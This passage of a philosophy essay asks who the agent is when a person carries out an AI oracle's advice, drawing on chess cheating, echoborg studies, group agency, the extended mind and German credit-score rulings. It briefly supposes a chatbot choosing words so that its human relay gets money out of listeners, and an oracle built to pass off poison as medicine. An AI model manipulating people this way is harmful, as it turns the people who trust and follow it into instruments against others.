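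How often people follow advice also depends on the oracle. In Luettgau and colleagues' study, giving GPT-4o personal information about its users raised the share who said they had followed its advice from 73.6% to 77.7%. Developers who wanted more people to follow their oracle's advice could look for other changes like this, so a rate measured with one oracle may underestimate the rate for the next.

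## Whether the agent is the oracle, the person or the two together

Even if a person does everything an oracle recommends, their compliance doesn't show who is acting. An outsider sees a series of purposeful actions, which could be attributed in at least four ways. The agent could be the person, using the oracle as an instrument, or the oracle, using the person as one. The two could also form a joint agent, or there could be no single agent behind the actions.

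People already have firm opinions about several arrangements in which one party chooses and another carries out the choice:

| Arrangement | Who or what chooses | Who carries it out | Whom people usually treat as the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| A chess player secretly relays an engine's moves | The engine | The player | The player, who is a cheat |
| A woman repeats a chatbot's words from an earpiece | The chatbot | The woman | The woman, if they don't know about the earpiece |
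| A company does what its board decides | The board | Managers and staff | The company |
| A driver follows a navigation app | The app | The driver | The driver |

The work is divided in the same way in every row, but the usual verdicts differ, so they must depend on something else.

### A chess player with a hidden engine

The French grandmaster Sébastien Feller won an individual medal at the 2010 Chess Olympiad. Disciplinary bodies later found that another player in France had been running Feller's positions through a chess engine and texting the moves to the team's coach, who signaled them by standing at particular tables in the hall. Feller denied it, but the International Chess Federation banned all three men.

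A player who cheats like this physically does the same thing Aja Huang did for AlphaGo. Nobody calls Huang a cheat, because everyone knew which moves were AlphaGo's and Huang wasn't trying to win anything with them. The cheat wants a medal and uses the engine to get it. Treating him as the agent and the engine as his instrument explains why the federation bans him and not the engine, why he entered the tournament, and why he stops looking for signals when an arbiter walks past. It doesn't explain his moves, which you'd predict by studying the engine.

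The philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe pointed out that a person can do something intentionally under one description and not under another. When a chess player cheats by playing an engine's moves, "winning a medal dishonestly" describes what the player chose, while "putting the knight on f5 rather than e3" describes what the engine chose. So "Who is the agent?" can have two correct answers, depending on which act the question is about.

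Daniel Dennett's intentional stance can be used to test such answers. Someone who takes this stance towards a thing treats it as having beliefs and desires, and predicts that it will do whatever is rational given them. Chess computers were one of Dennett's standard examples, because the easiest way to predict a good program's move is to look for the best move. He thought that if we can predict something's behaviour reliably this way, and much better than by other methods, it really has beliefs and desires.

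By this test, the engine is an agent that wants to win the game, and the player is an agent that wants the medal. The pair also passes, because an unsuspecting opponent will do well to treat the person across the board as one brilliant player. The test therefore can't single out one of the three as the agent. But if the pair is an agent in its own right, treating it as one ought to give better predictions than treating the engine and the player separately, and sometimes it gives worse ones.

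Suppose the engine finds a sacrifice that is certain to win if the player gets the next four moves right, which he can't do without help. If he played a quiet move instead, he would win 80% of the time on his own. The engine recommends the sacrifice. He needs all four of its signals to win, and each has only a 90% chance of reaching him, so the sacrifice would win about 66% of the time. A single agent with those chances would play the quiet move. An obedient player and his engine play the sacrifice, because neither is deciding on behalf of the pair. A player who understood the risk and overruled the engine would make the pair behave more like one agent.

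The example also counts against the view that the engine is using the player. If it were, it would take the bad connection into account, as the outcome oracle did with the council's reluctance, and recommend the quiet move. An ordinary engine evaluates the position on the board, and it would display the same move even if nobody were there to play it.

### People who speak a chatbot's words

In *A truly human interface*, Corti and Gillespie (2015) introduced the "echoborg", a person who speaks a chatbot's words aloud in real time. The method goes back to the psychologist Stanley Milgram, who in the late 1970s had people repeat the words of a hidden speaker. When 11- and 12-year-old children repeated Milgram's own words in interviews with teachers, none of the teachers noticed.

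In two of Corti and Gillespie's three studies, each participant in the echoborg group talked for ten minutes with a woman sitting about six feet away. A researcher in another room typed what the participant said into a chatbot and read its reply into a microphone. The woman heard the reply through a hidden earpiece and repeated it. Other participants spoke aloud but read the replies on a screen. In the remaining study, participants typed to two partners, a chatbot and a human, and knew that the women in front of them were only relaying the replies. The chatbots were weak, mainly Cleverbot, which builds its replies from earlier conversations with people on the internet.

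| What participants were told | Replies on a screen | Replies spoken by a person |
|---|---|---|
| One of your two partners is a chatbot | 21 of 21 identified the human | 18 of 20 identified the human |
| Your partner is either giving you a chatbot's words or pretending to be a chatbot | 11 of 30 said "pretending" | 22 of 28 said "pretending" |
| Nothing about chatbots | 14 of 21 felt they had talked to a computer | 3 of 20 felt they had |

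Having a person speak Cleverbot's words didn't help it pass for human when people could compare it directly with a real person, but it made people much more likely to attribute the words to the speaker. In the last study, 15 of the 20 people who met the woman thought she was acting or using a script. They were also less comfortable than the people who read the words on a screen. *The Body That Speaks*, a later paper about the method, adds that participants tended to think an echoborg was either acting or had something like social anxiety. They noticed that the conversation was odd and attributed this to the person in front of them.

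The woman was an agent, since she had agreed to take part and was doing a job, but she didn't choose the words. Cleverbot produced them without trying to get anything from the listener, and the two together had no goal for the conversation either. The "no single agent" view therefore seems right about the content of the conversation, because nobody meant what was said.

That view would be wrong about a chatbot that chose each reply to get the listener to give it money. The woman would then be saying things chosen for their effect, and it would be fair to say the chatbot was using her. She might not notice any difference, because repeating words feels much the same however they were chosen.

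Some social scientists would object to looking for the agent inside the arrangement. Timaite and Castelle (2025), in *Agents without Agency*, argue that people attribute agency to one another and to machines in particular social settings, and that it isn't a property an individual has. The attribution can vary with the observer. The echoborg results support part of this, since 37% of people in one setting and 79% in the other took the same chatbot for a human impostor.

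But everyone who gave it that credit was mistaken. A chatbot selected the words whatever the listeners believed, so at least one relevant fact doesn't depend on observers. Timaite and Castelle could answer that selecting words isn't yet agency, and that society decides whom to hold accountable for them. They also warn that companies can benefit from calling their products agents, because doing so can shift blame for what a product does away from its makers.

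### A company and its board

The best evidence that joint agents exist comes from organizations. A board of directors is rather like a planning oracle. It passes resolutions, and other people carry them out by signing leases and hiring staff. When they do, people say that the company has opened a factory, and hardly anyone means this as a figure of speech. Chai and Railton (2025), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, likewise allow that an organized group of agents can itself be capable of agency.

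The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit set out conditions for this in their book *Group Agency* (2011). A group agent forms views about the world, has aims, and acts on both, and it has to keep its views reasonably consistent. This last condition is harder to meet than it sounds. Suppose a company will build a factory if, and only if, demand will last and the site will be ready, and its three directors vote on each point:

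| | Will demand last? | Will the site be ready? | Build? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Director 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Director 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Director 3 | No | Yes | No |
| **Majority** | **Yes** | **Yes** | **No** |

Each director's views are consistent, but a majority accepts each of the two reasons for building and a majority votes against building. The company must overrule at least one of these majorities to have a coherent position that it can explain to its bank. If it goes by the reasons, it builds the factory even though two of its three directors think it shouldn't. A company can therefore hold a position that most of its directors reject, which is why List and Pettit think its agency is more than a summary of theirs.

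An oracle and an obedient follower never face this problem, because the pair's position on every question is the oracle's. They are still one agent, but only in the way that a general and a perfectly disciplined army are. Treating the pair as a joint agent is more informative when both contribute, for example when the oracle proposes a plan, the person rejects half of it for reasons the oracle didn't have, and they do something that neither would have chosen alone. Reliable obedience makes this richer kind of joint agent less likely, even though it is supposed to complete the agent.

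Companies also last. If all three directors resign, the company still owes its debts and has to honor its contracts. If Jackson Greathouse Fall had switched from GPT-4 to another model halfway through, he would have kept the website, the cash and the goal of making money. If someone else had taken over from Fall and started a new conversation, GPT-4 would have known only what that person typed in about the business. Fall's side held almost everything that kept their business going, so it looks more like a man with a consultant than a company. If an oracle kept detailed records about a forgetful user, the oracle's side would hold more of what kept the two going.

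### A driver and a navigation app

The view that the person is the agent and the oracle an instrument seems most natural for a driver with a navigation app. The driver sets the destination. The app chooses the turns, and chooses new ones if the driver misses one. The driver deals with everything the app can't detect, such as a child running into the road. (With only one driver, the app can also treat the traffic as given, because one car hardly affects it.)

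An ordinary driver following directions is more than a passenger because driving between instructions takes constant observation and choice. Choosing the destination isn't enough to make the driver the agent, since a passenger in a driverless taxi chooses it too, and Chai and Railton count the taxi as an agent. "Turn left in 200 meters" leaves the person much more to observe and decide than "knight to f5" does.

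A well-known theory in the philosophy of mind suggests the app could be part of the driver. In "The Extended Mind" (1998), Andy Clark and David Chalmers describe a man named Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and uses a notebook to record what he needs to remember. When he wants to go to a museum, he looks up the address and walks to 53rd Street. A woman named Inga remembers the address and walks there too. Clark and Chalmers argue that Otto believed the museum was on 53rd Street even before he opened the notebook, because the notebook does for him what memory does for Inga. It matters that he always has it with him, can consult it easily and trusts it automatically. They are less sure whether he must also have consciously accepted its contents in the past.

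A driver who uses the same app for every journey meets all of these conditions except perhaps the last. If they are enough, there is one agent, the driver, whose mind extends into the phone.

But premise 3 also relies on automatic trust to make the driver the app's actuator. Following something more reliably strengthens both the case that it is part of you and the case that you are part of it, so you can't use compliance to decide between them.

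How the content got there is a better guide than how much the person trusts it. Otto filled his notebook himself, for his own purposes. If a rival museum paid someone to alter the address, he would trust the new entry just as much, but following it would serve the rival's purposes. An app that always chooses the fastest road works as an extension of the driver. A version that adds two minutes to pass a sponsor's restaurant also works for the sponsor, even though the driver follows it just as readily.

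### The Chinese Room

John Searle's well-known Chinese Room argument, from 1980, bears on whether a person and a set of instructions can together be more than either is alone. A man who knows no Chinese sits in a room with a rulebook in English. People pass him questions in Chinese, and he follows the rules for matching and copying symbols to return answers that a native speaker could have written. Searle concluded that following a program isn't enough for understanding, since the man follows one perfectly and still doesn't understand Chinese.

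According to the "systems reply" to Searle's Chinese room argument, the man is only one part of a system, and the understanding belongs to the whole system of man, rulebook and paper. Searle answered that the man could memorize the rulebook and work outdoors. There would then be no system apart from him, and he still wouldn't know what any of the symbols meant. Defenders respond that his head would then contain a second system that does understand.

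The man in the room carries out the steps that produce an answer, whereas an oracle's follower acts on an answer the oracle has already produced. But the systems reply and the joint view both depend on the principle that a whole can have an ability that none of its parts has. That principle seems right in general, as the company's factory shows, but it doesn't follow that an oracle and its follower together have such an ability.

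Searle's answer has a counterpart in chess. Grandmasters spend months memorizing engine analysis, and a memorized move played in a tournament counts as their own, whereas receiving the same move through an earpiece is cheating. Memorizing the move changes who gets credit for it, although the player may not understand it any better.

How much this matters for oracles depends on whether an agent has to understand anything. Under the five-step definition it doesn't, so a chess engine can be an agent even if Searle is right that running a program can't provide understanding. If agency does require understanding and Searle is right, no oracle is an agent merely because of its program, and the human is the only remaining candidate.

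### "Agency without intelligence"

Luciano Floridi, a philosopher of information, argued in 2023 that language models can act successfully without understanding anything, so we have "liberated agency from intelligence". Van Lier (2023) disagrees in *Understanding Large Language Models through the Lens of Artificial Agency*, arguing that a model like ChatGPT produces meaningful text only with a user who knows what to ask, checks the result and corrects it. On this view, the model and the human together are the agent that writes, and because the human thinks, that agent isn't free of intelligence. Van Lier takes the idea of collaborative agency from Sven Nyholm, who proposed it for automated cars and weapons and described it as a hierarchy in which humans supervise the machines.

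Van Lier also objects that Floridi uses the word "agent" too loosely. In earlier work with J. W. Sanders, he counted as an agent anything that initiates a change in its environment, and the two accepted that a man doesn't differ from an earthquake by this standard. Most oracles that have a reader would also be agents by this standard. Van Lier reserves the word for things that can decide for themselves what they do, or at least how they do it, and leaves open whether language models qualify.

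She is right about the definition, but her argument about collaboration works only if the human is supervising the oracle. Someone who has promised to do everything the oracle says doesn't check or correct its answers, so the collaboration lacks the supervision that was supposed to make it intelligent. Needing a partner also doesn't show that the partner is part of the agent, just as a pianist's need for a piano doesn't make the piano a performer.

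In *AI is not an agent*, Margaryan (2025) rejects views like Floridi's and van Lier's. She argues that AI is a tool and should stay one. In her account, an agent needs forethought, intention and the ability to regulate and reflect on its own conduct, which machines currently lack. She considers it a deep mistake to speak of "conjoined agency" between people and machines, because doing so puts persons and artifacts on the same level.

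If Margaryan is right, the person who follows an oracle is always the only agent, however little they contribute, so a human remains answerable for what happens. But then a thermometer and the retention oracle from the diet example are both tools, and the word "tool" no longer marks the difference that matters to someone deciding which to obey. Part of her case is about how people ought to treat AI, and that can't establish how a particular system selects its answers. She also warns that people may come to depend on the logic built into their tools and lose autonomy as a result. This dependence is much of what worries critics of oracles, and it can develop even if the oracle isn't an agent.

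### A credit score that counts as a decision

Judges have faced a real version of this problem. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, predicts how likely people are to repay their debts and sends the scores to lenders. A lender refused a loan to a woman, known in the proceedings as OQ, after getting a negative report from SCHUFA. She asked the agency what data it held on her. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its methods, but kept the details secret. It also said, as the maker of an oracle might, that it only supplied information and its partners made the decisions.

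In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that a credit score was itself an automated decision. The EU's data protection regulation gives people a right not to be subject to certain automated decisions, and the judgment lists three conditions for that right to apply: there must be a decision, it must rest solely on automated processing, and it must affect the person legally or in a similarly significant way. The court read "decision" broadly enough to include calculating a score. The processing by SCHUFA, the credit agency, was clearly automated. The effect was significant because lenders drew "strongly" on the score, and the German court that referred the case had found that banks refuse a loan in almost all cases when the score is too low.

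The judges worried about a gap in protection. If only the bank's refusal had counted as a decision, SCHUFA wouldn't have had to explain the score, and the bank couldn't have explained it because the bank generally doesn't know how SCHUFA calculates the score.

SCHUFA's score is a prediction based on how similar people have behaved. The court's test doesn't require the agency to choose a score for its effect on the bank, so the test includes something like premise 3 but not premise 4. The ruling is therefore not evidence that the scoring system is an agent. But it does show that a court can impose some of a decision-maker's duties on the supplier of a prediction that others follow, without deciding whether the system is an agent. The finding about banks also covers only low scores, which almost always led to a refusal. The court didn't need to find that a high score led to a loan.

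Courts and regulators have since applied the ruling in different ways. PPC Land's *German court says SCHUFA must explain why credit scores hurt consumers* reports that the administrative court in Wiesbaden found that SCHUFA hadn't properly explained a score of 85.96% to someone whose loan application then failed. Datenschutz notizen's *Automated credit scoring under scrutiny in Europe* reports that in September 2025 the Austrian data protection authority barred another agency, KSV1870, from calculating and passing on a complainant's scores for use in automated decisions without consent. But in *Kein Unterlassungsanspruch gegen automatisiertes Scoring* (2025), the Munich Higher Regional Court required claimants to show that someone's decision had rested mainly on the score.

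*Auskunft zum SCHUFA-Score* (Pfitzer, 2026) summarizes a case that Germany's Federal Court of Justice decided on October 21, 2026. A man had received a table of his scores from the credit agency SCHUFA, with no explanation. In reports to the same bank, his estimated chance of meeting his obligations ranged from 2.13% to 22.43%. The judges held that calculating a score is a decision even before the agency sends the score to anyone, but that the decision significantly affects the person only if a third party relies mainly on the score. SCHUFA said that it had calculated one of the man's scores only for his own information. If that's true, he has no right to an explanation of that score.

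This separates choosing an output from the output taking effect, much as premise 1 does. The unsent score is like an oracle's answer that everyone ignores.

The judges also considered whether the bank would have refused anyway, which a customer can hardly find out. They decided that it's enough to show that the agency sent a score and that an unfavorable decision followed around the same time. Courts will then presume that the score was decisive unless the agency can cast doubt on that presumption. Banks have a legal duty to assess creditworthiness for themselves, but the judges said this duty doesn't show how much weight the score carries in practice.

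The man hasn't won yet, because the court sent his case and three similar ones back to Dresden for a new hearing (ntv, *Auskunft über Schufa-Score*, 2026). In *Transparenz erst, wenn es wehtut* ("Transparency only once it hurts"), Hubrig (2026) warns against dismissing the rulings as outdated because SCHUFA is replacing its old model. She thinks they set a dangerous course for the future.

### The innocent agent

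Criminal courts have long held that someone who gets an unsuspecting person to carry out a crime has committed the act themselves. The courts treat the unsuspecting person as an "innocent agent."

In the 1840 English case *R v Michael*, a mother who wanted her baby dead gave the baby's nurse a bottle of laudanum, a form of opium, and said it was medicine. The nurse didn't think the baby needed any and put the bottle on the mantelpiece. Some days later, the nurse's five-year-old son gave the baby a large dose, and the baby died. The judges upheld the mother's murder conviction, as if she had given the poison with her own hand.

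This is the closest legal model for the view that an oracle can use a person. The nurse was an agent in the ordinary sense, and she even declined to follow the instruction. But she lacked the knowledge that would have made giving the dose a crime. If she had known what was in the bottle and given it to the baby, she would have been guilty of murder herself, even though the mother had chosen the poison and the dose.

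The model breaks down if an oracle takes the mother's place. Courts can't convict software, so there may be no guilty party to attribute the act to. If developers deliberately built an oracle to pass off poison as medicine, they would be in the mother's position, and the software would just be a tool, like the label on the bottle. If they were careless, they might be liable for negligence. But if they took every reasonable precaution and the user had no reason for suspicion, nobody may be to blame. Philosophers call this a responsibility gap. Van Lier quotes Andreas Matthias's account of it, in which nobody has enough control over a machine's actions to be responsible for them.

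When a human carries out the answers, the responsibility gap is narrower because there is always someone who acted and could have refused. But that person can also get more blame than they deserve if they had no realistic way of checking the answers. Holding the user responsible doesn't excuse the developers, since more than one person can be fully responsible for the same act, just as two people who plan a murder together are each fully guilty of it.

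A person can therefore be answerable for an act even if something else determined what they did. A driver who follows an app the wrong way down a one-way street gets the fine, although the route came from the app. Fall told GPT-4 not to do anything illegal, but if it had given him false environmental claims for the website and he had published them without checking, he could have been liable even though the claims weren't his idea.
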